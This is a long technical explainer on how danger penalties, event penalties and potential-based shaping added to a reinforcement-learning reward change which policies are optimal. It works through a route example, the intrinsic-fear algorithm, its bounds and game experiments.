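# How danger penalties added to reward change which policies are optimal

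## Rewards, optimal policies and danger estimates

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot controller, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The designer chooses the reward, a number given after each action that represents how well the task is going. The worst outcomes, such as a crash or a fall, often happen so rarely in training that the reward carries almost no information about them. One remedy is to train a second model to estimate how close the agent is to disaster, and to include its output in the reward. Depending on its form, this addition can not only speed up learning but also change which behavior earns the most reward, and therefore what a fully trained agent does.

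### States, rewards and optimal policies

At each step the agent is in a state, which describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. It takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, which may be partly random. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to a terminal state.

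The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Delay does not reduce a reward's value when the discount factor γ is 1, and only the next reward counts when γ is 0. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the example of a final reward of 1 with γ = 0.99. The reward is worth 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17, so discounting favors the quicker path.

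The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the return the agent can expect from there on if it follows that policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Several policies can tie, but they then share one value function, V*, which satisfies Bellman's equation:

V*(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ · E V*(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and E V*(s′) is the average value of the next state. Anyone who knows the rules of the task can compute values backwards from the end of the episode, and an optimal policy picks an action that attains the maximum in each state. The task return, J, is the expected total reward a policy earns, excluding any danger term the designer adds.

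### The route example

An agent stands 6 steps from an edge and can travel to a goal for a reward of 20. Each move reduces the return by 1. The short route takes 6 moves, through states 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 steps from the edge, and the agent has a 10% chance of falling on the last move. The long route takes 10 moves, through one state 5 steps from the edge and eight states 4 steps from it, and has no risk of a fall. The agent may also decline the task, for a return of 0. Rewards are not discounted.

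The fall is the catastrophe the designer wants to avoid. It ends the episode without further penalty, so the agent only misses out on the 20. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) deals with tasks of this type, in which termination gives the learner a single bit of information about failure.

On the short route, the state 1 step from the edge has a value of 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17. The value falls by 1 for each earlier state, so the start has a value of 12.

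| Choice | Moves | Chance of a fall | Task return (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 6 | 10% | 0.9 × 20 − 6 = 12 |
| Long route | 10 | 0 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The task-optimal policy takes the short route and falls one time in ten. Falls reduce the agent's total reward by an average of 2 per episode through missed goal rewards, while the detour would reduce it by 4 through extra moves. The risky route is therefore optimal under the reward as the designer wrote it, and taking it is not a failure of learning.

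### Why rare catastrophes teach a learner little

An agent that falls one time in ten will soon have plenty of falls to learn from. Many real catastrophes are far rarer but still matter. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that run continuously for more than a billion users, where a one-in-a-billion chance of a failure such as deleting a production database can still produce many such failures.

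*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) shows that a very large penalty for the accident itself makes the return highly variable. If an accident has probability p per episode, a learner needs 1/p episodes on average to encounter one. A penalty of size r lowers the expected return by only p × r, so r must be much larger than 1/p to outweigh the ordinary differences between policies. But the variance of the return then grows roughly as p × r².

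Suppose the probability of an accident in an episode, p, is one in a million and the penalty, r, is ten million. The penalty lowers the expected return by 10, while the standard deviation of the return is about 10,000. To estimate the average return with a standard error of 1, the learner would need about 100 million episodes, about a hundred of which would contain an accident. A bigger penalty gives accidents more weight but makes the average harder to estimate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard safety constraints should be enforced outside the learned part of the system, in a conventional trajectory planner.

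Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, found the same problem in the gradient, the estimated direction in which a learning algorithm adjusts the policy. The algorithm averages over samples of experience, and uneventful driving adds noise to the average but, in their model, nothing to its expected value. When one sample in a million is a critical event, the variance is at least a million times that of an estimate that counts only the critical samples. That figure depends on an independence assumption, which they think is most plausible early in training. Critical samples are also hard to identify. Crashes alone are not enough, because near misses show what successful avoidance looks like. The uneventful opening minutes of a crash recording, meanwhile, may contain nothing useful.

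Neural networks add a further difficulty because they can forget what they have learned. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes a toy game in which a player earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill and dies if it steps over the top edge. A standard deep Q-network, which learns the value of each action with a neural network, quickly found a good policy, but with continued training it collapsed into always moving toward the edge. As a policy improves, catastrophes disappear from the recent experience on which the network trains, and nothing then stops the policy from drifting back toward them. Replaying the catastrophic states more often did not help.

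### How a danger estimate is trained

The steps before a catastrophe are more numerous than the catastrophe itself, and often they are where the outcome is still open. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, picture a car that has not yet touched the pedestrian ahead but is going too fast to stop. It has passed a point of no return, a state from which every course of action ends in catastrophe. A useful warning has to come earlier. (The route example has no such point: even 1 step from the edge, the agent reaches the goal nine times in ten.)

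A danger estimate, F, is a learned number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe soon. In the simplest method, the designer picks a fear horizon, k, which is the number of steps before a catastrophe that count as dangerous. When an episode ends in catastrophe, its last k states go into a danger buffer with the label 1, and its earlier states go into a safe buffer with the label 0. Lipton and colleagues train a classifier on batches drawn half from each buffer, so old catastrophes stay in the training data even when new ones become rare.

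Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) use this method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. They label the states of a simulated four-legged robot by whether a failure follows within a set number of steps. They too keep two buffers and sample them at a fixed ratio, because failures grow rarer as the policy improves and the model would otherwise forget them. They give a danger label less weight the further off the failure is, because the link between the state and the failure is then less certain.

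Balanced sampling changes the scale of F, so its output ranks states by danger but is not a calibrated probability. Suppose 10 of 100 trips along the short route end in a fall, k = 3, and every state of a successful trip goes into the safe buffer. The state 1 step from the edge then makes up a third of the danger buffer and about 16% of the safe buffer. A classifier that perfectly fits batches drawn half from each buffer will output 0.68 for that state, although the true chance of a fall from there is 0.10.

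Another recipe does without a fixed horizon. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) introduced a safety critic that estimates the probability of future failure from a state and an action, and trained it by dynamic programming, the same backward reasoning as in Bellman's equation. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, do this for robot manipulation. Each step carries a label c, which is 1 for a safety violation and 0 otherwise, and the critic's estimate Q moves toward the target

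y = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the policy takes in the next state and γ_risk is a discount factor for risk. A violation passes backward along the trajectory and fades with distance. With γ_risk = 0.9, the last move of the short route gets an estimate of 0.10, the move before it 0.09 and the first move 0.059. Every move of the long route gets 0, even though most of it runs 4 steps from the edge, because this kind of estimate depends on what the agent goes on to do.

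For the route example, it is enough to use a cleaner estimate, F, that is 1 in every state at most k steps from the edge and 0 elsewhere, regardless of the agent's route. The danger zone is the set of states where F = 1. Zone visits, N, are the expected number of danger-zone states a policy passes through in an episode, not counting the fall. With k = 3, N is 3 on the short route and 0 on the long one.

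### Three ways to put danger into the reward

A designer can use a danger estimate without changing the task reward. Ju and colleagues use theirs to correct risky actions just before the robot carries them out. Shithil and Liu switch to a separate recovery policy when the predicted risk, or the uncertainty about it, is too high. The recovery policy's only reward is the negative of the predicted risk. The alternative is to change the main policy's reward. In the formulas below, r is the task reward for a move from state s to state s′.

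An event penalty charges a cost C only when the catastrophe happens:

r′ = r − C if s′ is a catastrophe, and r′ = r otherwise

A one-time penalty C for catastrophe requires no danger estimate. Without discounting, a policy's expected total becomes J, its expected reward before the penalty, minus C times its probability of catastrophe. Thomas and colleagues use a harsher version, in which the agent stays in the violation state forever and receives a penalty of C at every step, for a total discounted penalty of C/(1 − γ).

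A fear penalty charges for danger, whether or not anything goes wrong:

r′ = r − λF(s′)

The penalty weight λ converts the danger estimate into units of reward. With the clean estimate and no discounting, the total is J − λN. Lipton and colleagues' intrinsic fear algorithm adds a penalty of this form.

Potential-based shaping charges for changes in danger. A potential, Φ, is any function of the state, and the added term is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

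r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To make danger unattractive, the designer can set Φ = −λF. On the undiscounted route, the agent loses λ of reward when it enters the danger zone, loses nothing while moving inside it, and regains λ when it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a term of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property known as policy invariance.

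With k = 3, the six moves of the short route have the following penalties. The goal and the fall both end the episode and have a potential of 0.

| Move | Event penalty | Fear penalty | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 5 steps from the edge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To 4 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To 3 steps | 0 | λ | λ |
| To 2 steps | 0 | λ | 0 |
| To 1 step | 0 | λ | 0 |
| Last move | C, one time in ten | 0 | −λ (a refund) |

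All three terms discourage approaching the edge in some way, but they can differ in which of the three options they make optimal, and so in what a fully trained agent chooses and how much task return it gives up. Switching from the short route to the long one and declining the task both end the falls, but switching reduces task return from 12 to 10, while declining reduces it to 0.

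## The view that a fear penalty costs little task return

Lipton and colleagues developed intrinsic fear to stop neural networks from repeating mistakes that they had already learned to avoid. They argued that the penalty would do this while barely reducing task return. Their argument relies on avoidable catastrophes, which are states that an optimal policy would never visit. A perfect driver, for example, never hits a pedestrian and rarely comes close. If other tasks are like this, a penalty on near-catastrophic states mostly affects bad policies and has little effect on the best one.

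### Why a network repeats old mistakes

When a learner keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, the low value it records after a catastrophe, such as stepping over an edge, stays unchanged until the agent takes that action in that state again. Tables become impractical when the states are images or continuous measurements, so a deep Q-network computes all its values from one shared set of weights. Each update for one state therefore shifts the values of other states.

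Training on safe experience can thus undo what the network learned about the edge. Lipton and colleagues call the resulting cycle of safety and relapse the Sisyphean curse, after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to push the same boulder uphill forever.

A larger memory slows the cycle but does not end it. Suppose an agent passes through 1,000 danger-zone states early in training and then avoids the zone for 10 million steps. Even if the network trains on uniform samples of everything the agent has seen, only about one state in 10,000 comes from the zone, so one appears in a batch of 32 about every 300 updates. *Map-based Experience Replay* (2023) notes that long runs of similar data, which are normal in reinforcement learning, make forgetting worse.

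Sudden losses of skill are common in deep Q-networks, but rare data may not be the only cause. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) describes how an agent can average more than 400 points in the game Breakout and then, after further training, only about 200. The agent picks the action with the highest learned value, so an update can make the values more accurate overall and still reverse the order of two nearly tied actions. Lipton and colleagues examined another possible cause: a deep Q-network learns about the best policy while following a partly random one. They tested a variant that learns the value of the policy it actually follows, and the catastrophes continued.

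Saunders and his co-workers ran a more direct test. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained an agent to play Pong and declared it a catastrophe for the paddle to go near the bottom of the screen. They set an event penalty larger than the highest return the agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worth its price. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes but kept causing them at a low, apparently steady rate. To find out why, the researchers turned to an agent whose forbidden moves a trained classifier blocked, and counted how often it attempted them:

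| How the agent chooses actions | Attempts per episode while learning continues | Attempts per episode with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the network was still learning, but switching off learning did. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 0.3. This agent learned its policy directly, so near-ties between action values are an unlikely explanation. The experiment supports the forgetting argument and shows that a very large event penalty does not solve the problem. Intrinsic fear is meant for agents that keep learning. Where learning can be stopped, stopping it is a simpler remedy, because the agent can then no longer forget.

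### How the algorithm works

The intrinsic fear agent has a deep Q-network and a fear model, the danger classifier described earlier. The two networks have the same architecture except for the output layer.

At each step the agent usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally a random one. It stores the experience in an ordinary replay buffer and, after a catastrophe, sorts the episode's states into the danger and safe buffers. If the episode was shorter than k steps, all its states count as dangerous. After every step the agent updates the Q-network once on a batch from the replay buffer and the fear model once on a balanced batch from the danger and safe buffers.

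Only the Q-network's learning target differs from the standard algorithm. The target is the number toward which an update moves the value of the action taken. Without fear, it is the reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. Lipton and colleagues subtract the fear penalty:

y = r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The target is written without a discount factor. Suppose the reward is 0.5, the best action in the next state has a value of 30, the danger estimate for that state is 0.8 and the penalty weight is 40. The ordinary target would be 30.5, and the penalty of 32 lowers it to −1.5. Because each target includes the value of the next state, later updates carry the penalty back to earlier states, where the agent could still have turned away.

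If the next state ends the episode, the target is r − λ. The algorithm therefore includes an event penalty of size λ as well as the danger penalty. This suits games where every episode ends in a catastrophe. In the route example, it would also penalize the agent for reaching the goal, so the rule would need to distinguish good endings from bad ones.

The penalty increases linearly from zero to its full weight, over a million steps in the game Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Early episodes all last fewer than 20 steps, so with a fear horizon of 20, every state the agent has seen counts as dangerous, and applying the full penalty from the start made training diverge.

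The danger zone that the fear model learns also depends on what the agent does. Lipton and colleagues define a danger state by the shortest possible path to a catastrophe, but the labels come from the paths the agent actually took. A state near an edge might never enter the danger buffer if the agent always turns away in time. The proofs below avoid this complication by treating the danger estimate as fixed.

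### The bound on lost return

The first version of the paper, from 2016, included a theorem for the ideal case. If the fear model is perfect and the optimal policy never enters the danger zone, the penalty doesn't change that policy's return but lowers the return of any policy that does enter the zone, so the optimal policy stays optimal. The 2018 revision allows the optimal policy to spend some of its time in the zone.

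Its Theorem 1 measures return as average reward per step, with each reward between 0 and 1. Let π* be a task-optimal policy and π_F a policy that is optimal once the designer has added the penalty. If π* spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone, then

J(π*) − J(π_F) ≤ λε

The proof has four steps:

1. Under the penalized reward, π* still collects J(π*) from the task and pays at most λ in a share ε of its steps. It therefore earns at least J(π*) − λε.
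2. The policy π_F is the best one under the penalized reward, so its penalized return is also at least J(π*) − λε.
3. The penalty only ever takes reward away, so the task return of π_F is at least as high as its penalized return.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give J(π_F) ≥ J(π*) − λε, which is the theorem.

With a penalty weight of 0.5 and an optimal policy that spends 2% of its time in the zone, the agent loses at most 0.01 task reward per step. If several policies tie for optimal, the loss is zero as long as one of them stays out of the zone. The proof doesn't use the limits on the reward, but those limits mean that no policy can lose more than 1 per step. At a weight of 40, the bound is therefore uninformative once the optimal policy spends 2.5% or more of its time in the zone.

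Step 3 drops the penalty on π_F. With the clean 0-or-1 danger estimate, that penalty is exactly λε_F, where ε_F is the share of time π_F spends in the zone. Keeping this term gives a loss of at most λ(ε − ε_F), so the agent gives up at most λ of task return for each zone visit it avoids. Since the loss cannot be negative, a fear penalty with a positive weight never leads an optimal agent to spend more time in the zone than π* did.

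A second improvement comes from step 1, which works for any policy and not only for π*. The argument also holds for totals per episode, with zone visits N in place of the share of time. Whatever policy π one picks, π_F does at least as well under the penalized reward:

J(π_F) ≥ J(π_F) − λN(π_F) ≥ J(π) − λN(π)

Subtracting both ends from J(π*) and choosing the most favorable π gives

J(π*) − J(π_F) ≤ min over policies π of [ J(π*) − J(π) + λN(π) ]

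For any policy π, the loss is at most π's shortfall in task return plus its penalty. Setting π = π* gives Theorem 1. Choosing a policy that never enters the zone gives a bound that does not grow with the penalty weight.

In the route example, let the danger zone consist of the states fewer than 3 steps from the edge, so that k = 2. The short route passes through two such states and the long route through none. By Theorem 1, the loss is at most 2λ. The long route has a shortfall of 2 and incurs no penalty, so the sharper bound is the smaller of 2λ and 2. The agent switches to the long route when λ exceeds 1, because the short route's penalized return, 12 − 2λ, is then less than the long route's return of 10.

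| Penalty weight (λ) | Theorem 1 bound | Sharper bound | Actual loss | Actual loss with the long route closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 40 | 80 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

The last column shows the case where the agent can only take the short route or decline the task. Above a weight of 6, it declines and loses the entire task return of 12. Whether a heavy fear penalty reduces task return only slightly therefore depends on whether the task has a safe alternative almost as good as the best policy. Theorem 1 omits this factor because it is stated only in terms of how often the best policy enters the zone.

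### Errors in the learned danger estimate

Theorem 1 takes the danger estimate as given, but a real fear model makes mistakes. Theorem 2 of the revised paper bounds the loss these mistakes cause. It compares a policy that is optimal under the learned estimate with one that is optimal under the true danger zone, both evaluated on the reward with the true penalty. The bound therefore covers lost penalized return, which is in addition to any task return the agent would lose under a perfectly accurate penalty.

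The theorem also lets the agent plan with a discount factor, γ_plan, smaller than the real one, γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss is at most on the order of

λ · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_plan) · (d + log(1/δ))/n + (γ − γ_plan)/(1 − γ_plan)

Here n is the number of labeled states. The VC dimension, d, measures the flexibility of a family of classifiers as the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. The first part of the bound comes from classification errors and shrinks as n grows. The second part is the loss from planning less far ahead. When the two discount factors are equal, the second part disappears, and the first is roughly the penalty weight times the classifier's error rate.

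The proof limits that error rate to 3200 × (d + log(1/δ))/n. For a VC dimension of 100 and 95% confidence, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% requires about 33 million labeled states. At a weight of 40, a 1% error rate still allows a loss of about 0.4 per step. Reducing that limit to 0.01 per step requires about 1.3 billion labeled states.

Lipton and colleagues took the form of this error bound from learning theory. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved that a logarithmic factor could be removed from the standard bounds on how many samples a learner needs. But Hanneke's method trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote, whereas Theorem 2 assumes a single classifier with the fewest errors on its training data. *Majority-of-Three* (2024) explains that single classifiers of this kind do not achieve the improved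 bound in general.

There are two ways to repair the mismatch in the proof. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proves that a vote among three classifiers is enough if each one trains on its own third of the data, so a designer could use three fear models. But the constant in that proof is 10 million, so guaranteeing an error rate of 1% would require about 100 billion labeled states. The other way is to use an older bound that includes an extra logarithmic factor. Hanneke uses this bound as a lemma, and it applies to any single classifier that fits its training data perfectly. Its constant is much smaller, so about 280,000 states are enough for the same error rate and confidence. This repair is easy and gives a better guarantee at any realistic sample size.

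The danger labels violate two assumptions of these theorems, and this problem is harder to fix. The theorems assume that the samples are independent, but successive states of an episode are not. They also assume that some classifier in the family labels every point correctly. In the route example, the state 1 step from the edge ends up in both buffers, so no classifier can match both labels.

The fear model also trains on batches in which half the states are danger states, while a competent policy spends nearly all its time in safe ones. If the model misclassifies 1% of the states in these batches and all its errors are false alarms, it raises a false alarm in 2% of the safe states. If the policy visits safe states in the same proportions as the buffer contains them, a weight of 40 turns these false alarms into an average penalty of 0.8 per step, close to the largest reward a step can bring.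 The policy may also disproportionately visit states that the model gets wrong. In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues add a term to the bound for how far the visited states shift from one version of the fear model to the next. That term is small only when the policy has almost stopped changing.

One step of the proof fails for large penalties because it assumes that rewards are never negative, so that a larger discount factor can only raise a policy's value. These rewards include the fear penalty, and at a weight of 40 they can be as low as −40. Suppose a policy receives a reward of 0.5 now and then enters the danger zone, where the next reward is 0.5 − 40. If there are no further rewards, the policy's value is 0.5 with a discount factor of 0 and about −35 with a discount factor of 0.9.

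The error matters only when the agent plans with a smaller discount factor than the real one. In that case, allowing for negative rewards multiplies the second part of the bound by 1 + λ, which is 41 when the weight λ is 40. That part is already large before the correction, at 0.8 for a real discount factor of 0.99 and a planning factor of 0.95.

The proof of Theorem 1 gives a more useful guarantee. The proof requires only that the danger estimate lie between 0 and 1, not that it be accurate, so a designer can apply it directly to the learned estimate. The loss of task return is then at most λ times the average danger estimate in the states that the task-optimal policy visits. For a given λ, only alarms in those states raise this limit. Missed dangers do not raise it, but they weaken the protection.

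The sharper bound gives the designer a practical test. The designer runs the best available policy for some episodes and records its average task return and the average penalty it would incur. A policy that is optimal under the learned penalty must have a task return of at least that average return minus that average penalty. The test doesn't require a VC dimension or millions of labeled states, but it assumes that training finds the optimum of the penalized reward.

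The threshold for a fear response can also visibly affect an agent's behavior. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez and Sahin (2025) used a fear signal from a network with an added memory to train agents in environments whose deadly states give no informative reward. The agents learned to avoid these states. Changing the threshold for the fear response produced a range of behaviors that the researchers compared to anxiety disorders.

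### Results in games

Lipton and colleagues tested intrinsic fear on two simple problems and three Atari games. For the simple problems, they used networks with one hidden layer of 128 units and averaged the results over five runs. The first was Adventure Seeker, the hill game described earlier. A player can retreat from the edge within a few steps, so they chose a fear horizon of 5. They set the penalty weight to 40 and phased it in over 1,000 moves. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs of the game, while the standard deep Q-network kept dying.

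In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and it fails if the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. In early trials, a standard deep Q-network typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times. Intrinsic fear with a short fear horizon gave uneven results, but some agents survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred failures. When the researchers lengthened the horizon to 20, intrinsic fear again did far better than the standard network.

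The Atari games were Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway. Each lost life counted as a catastrophe, the penalty weight was 0.5 and the fear horizon was 5. Intrinsic fear improved the score in all three games, with larger gains in Asteroids and Freeway than in Seaquest. In Freeway, where a chicken scores only when it gets across a busy road, the standard network earned nothing over the first few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved quickly.

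By contrast, in Seaquest, a game in which the player shoots fish underwater, intrinsic fear raised the score significantly but left the rate of catastrophes about the same. The agents seemed to die less often early in training and more often later, when they were also scoring more. Lipton and colleagues suggested that the agents had come to accept more catastrophes in exchange for higher reward.

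The size of the penalty makes this explanation plausible. With a weight of 0.5 and a horizon of 5, the penalties for the states leading up to a death total at most 2.5 units of reward. If a riskier style of play earns more than that for each additional life it loses, it has the higher penalized reward. A small weight limits both the possible loss of task return and the protection it provides, because the agent can easily earn enough reward to offset the penalty.

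In Adventure Seeker, the penalty was far larger than any single reward, so Theorem 1 guarantees little. Its bound becomes vacuous if the task-optimal policy spends one step in 40 inside the danger zone. The reward increases toward the edge, which favors staying fairly close to it. The experiments measured rewards and catastrophes but not ε, so it is unclear whether the theorem applied.

### Where the benefit comes from

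The main objection to this view is that Theorem 1 gives its strongest guarantee for tasks in which the penalty has no lasting effect on the optimal policy. If the task-optimal policy never enters the danger zone, the theorem guarantees that the penalty does not reduce task return, but a perfect learner would already be safe without the penalty. If the task-optimal policy takes a dangerous path, as in the route example, the penalty could make a fully trained agent safer, but the bound also permits a large loss of task return.

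The reply is that real agents are not perfect learners. Lipton and colleagues describe two benefits that a penalty can have even when it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It can speed up learning, because the agent gets a signal several steps before a catastrophe and does not have to work out which earlier action caused it. It also keeps the network trained on dangers the agent no longer meets, since the danger buffer stores old examples. These benefits explain how a penalty can raise task return in experiments, which would be impossible if the agent were already optimal without it.

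The experiments partly support this reply. Freeway is good evidence for faster learning, and Adventure Seeker is good evidence for less forgetting. But comparing the penalized agent with a network that keeps failing does not show how much return it loses relative to the best possible policy. Adventure Seeker has a known exact solution, so researchers could measure that loss directly by comparing the optimal policies with and without the penalty.

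It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better memory and how much from the changed reward. Replaying catastrophic states more often, which improves memory without changing the reward, did not help in Lipton and colleagues' tests. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) reported a similar result for an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps. Restarting some training episodes from the starting points of earlier failures made the agent more cautious but did not improve its average reward. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues had instead tried a large penalty without a separate memory of past catastrophes, and the agent kept relapsing.

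Intrinsic fear combines a penalty with a lasting memory, and the combination worked where each part had failed in these other tests. The tasks and algorithms differed, so this is only suggestive. Still, if memory alone were enough, replay should have worked. Its failure suggests that the penalty also makes approaching the edge less attractive than it would be under the task reward alone. This helps an imperfect learner keep its distance, but it can also change which policy is optimal if the best policy for the task passes close to danger.

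*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets an explicit limit on fear instead of assuming that the best policy will rarely encounter danger. It trains a driving agent to perform its task well while keeping its average fear below a chosen level. If the task-optimal policy already satisfies this limit, a penalty weight of zero is enough and the agent loses no task return. Otherwise, the limit forces the agent to drive differently, and the designer accepts any resulting loss of task return. The method also gives unsafe endings a large negative learning target, so that a drive that ends in a safety violation always has a lower value than one that stays safe, however much reward the agent collected.

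## The view that danger should enter only as a potential

A fear penalty lowers the agent's reward for being near danger even when nothing goes wrong, which is why it can reduce task return. On another view, the reward should penalize only outcomes the designer cares about, and the danger estimate should only help the agent learn about them sooner. Potential-based shaping makes this possible, because an agent that loses reward on entering the danger zone regains it on leaving. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) compared this form with ordinary added rewards on a simulated robot and recommended it wherever designers can use it.

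### The invariance theorem

The result of Ng and colleagues that shaping preserves the optimal policies holds for every potential Φ and in every environment. The shortest proof adds up the shaping terms, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), over an episode. For three moves, from state s₀ to state s₃, their discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. After T moves, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever path the agent took. The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. In tasks that never end, discounting shrinks γᵀΦ(s_T) to zero as long as the potential is bounded.

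Ng and colleagues instead used Bellman's equation. They subtracted Φ(s) from both sides and found that the optimal value of each action under the shaped reward is its old value minus Φ(s). This changes the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action remains the best. The same relation holds for the values of any policy, so a policy whose value is 2 below the optimum before shaping is still 2 below it afterwards. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits Porteus with a similar result from 1975.

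Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, point out that the cancellation in the telescoping proof happens on every individual path, so the guarantee also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings.

In the route example with k = 3 and Φ = −λF, the agent loses reward when it enters the danger zone and regains the same amount on its last move, whether it reaches the goal or falls. The returns of the three options therefore stay at 12, 10 and 0 whether λ is 1 or 1,000. A fully trained agent still takes the short route and falls one time in ten.

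On this view, that result is correct, because under the designer's reward a fall is no worse than missing the 20. A designer who thinks a fall is worse than that has written the wrong reward and should correct it directly.

### Why no other added term has this guarantee

The theorem also has a converse, which is that any added term other than a potential difference changes the optimal policy in at least one environment. Potential differences are therefore the only added terms certain to preserve the optimal policy when the designer knows nothing about the environment.

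Without discounting, an added term that is not a potential difference can change which policy is optimal in some environments. If a term always has the same total on any two paths that share a start and an end, it is a potential difference, because we can define each state's potential as the total along any path to it from a fixed reference state. So a term that is not a potential difference must have different totals on some pair of paths between the same two states. Suppose they differ by 3. If these two paths are the only options, and the path with the lower added total earns 1 more in task reward, the added term makes the worse path optimal.

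The short and long routes are such a pair whenever the agent reaches the goal. The fear penalty subtracts 3λ on one route and nothing on the other.

The added rewards must also sum to zero along any path that returns to its start. Ng and colleagues discuss an agent on a simulated bicycle that received a bonus for riding toward a goal but no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the starting point. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the same kind of bonus in small grid worlds, and none of their 20 agents learned the task. An agent could collect discounted bonuses totaling about 2 by moving back and forth between two neighboring cells, while the reward for reaching the goal was at most 1.

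Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives another explanation by treating the agent's visits to states as a flow. On average, the agent must leave each intermediate state as often as it enters it, and the same is true of the danger zone. A penalty of λ for every entry and a bonus of λ for every exit therefore cancel under any policy. Other added reward terms cancel only if the designer tunes them to the task's transition probabilities.

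The converse guarantees only that a fear penalty changes the optimum in some environment, which may not be the designer's own. In the route example with k = 3, the short route stays optimal until λ exceeds 2/3. The converse is also not an objection to a designer who wants a different optimum. For example, in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) penalizes a robot arm for being close to obstacles so that its best path keeps a distance from them.

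Designers who want to preserve the optimal policy can often convert an existing reward term into potential form. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for doing this with intrinsic rewards, which an agent generates for itself. In two grid worlds, including one where the agent walks beside a cliff, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could also speed up training.

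### What happens at the end of an episode

The proof requires the final state to have a potential of 0. Grześ shows what goes wrong otherwise, using an example in which an agent can end an episode in either of two states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped reward is 1,000γ for entering the first state and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so the agent chooses the state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

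This mistake is easy to make with a danger estimate, because the estimate is highest for a robot that has fallen. Suppose the fallen state in the route example keeps a potential of −λ. An agent that falls then never gets its λ back. The agent falls one time in ten on the short route, so that route is worth 12 − 0.1λ, and the long route becomes optimal when λ exceeds 20.

Adding no shaping reward on the last move also fails, because the potential of the second-to-last state then stays in the total. On the short route, the agent would lose λ on entering the zone and never regain it, even when it reached the goal.

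| Choice | Final states have potential 0 | Fallen state keeps −λ | No shaping on the last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 12 | 12 − 0.1λ | 12 − λ |
| Long route | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long route is optimal when | never | λ > 20 | λ > 2 |

The middle case is exactly an event penalty of size λ. An agent trained this way may well be safer, and a designer could wrongly attribute the added safety to the potential.

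Grześ's rule also applies when the designer stops an episode after a fixed number of steps. The state where the episode stops gets a potential of 0 for that episode but keeps its usual potential in others.

The correct rule has the side effect of rewarding the fall itself with λ when the potential is negative near danger and 0 in the fallen state. This doesn't matter to a fully trained agent, which also takes into account the penalty of λ for entering the zone. But an agent that is still learning can get a positive reward for stepping over the edge.

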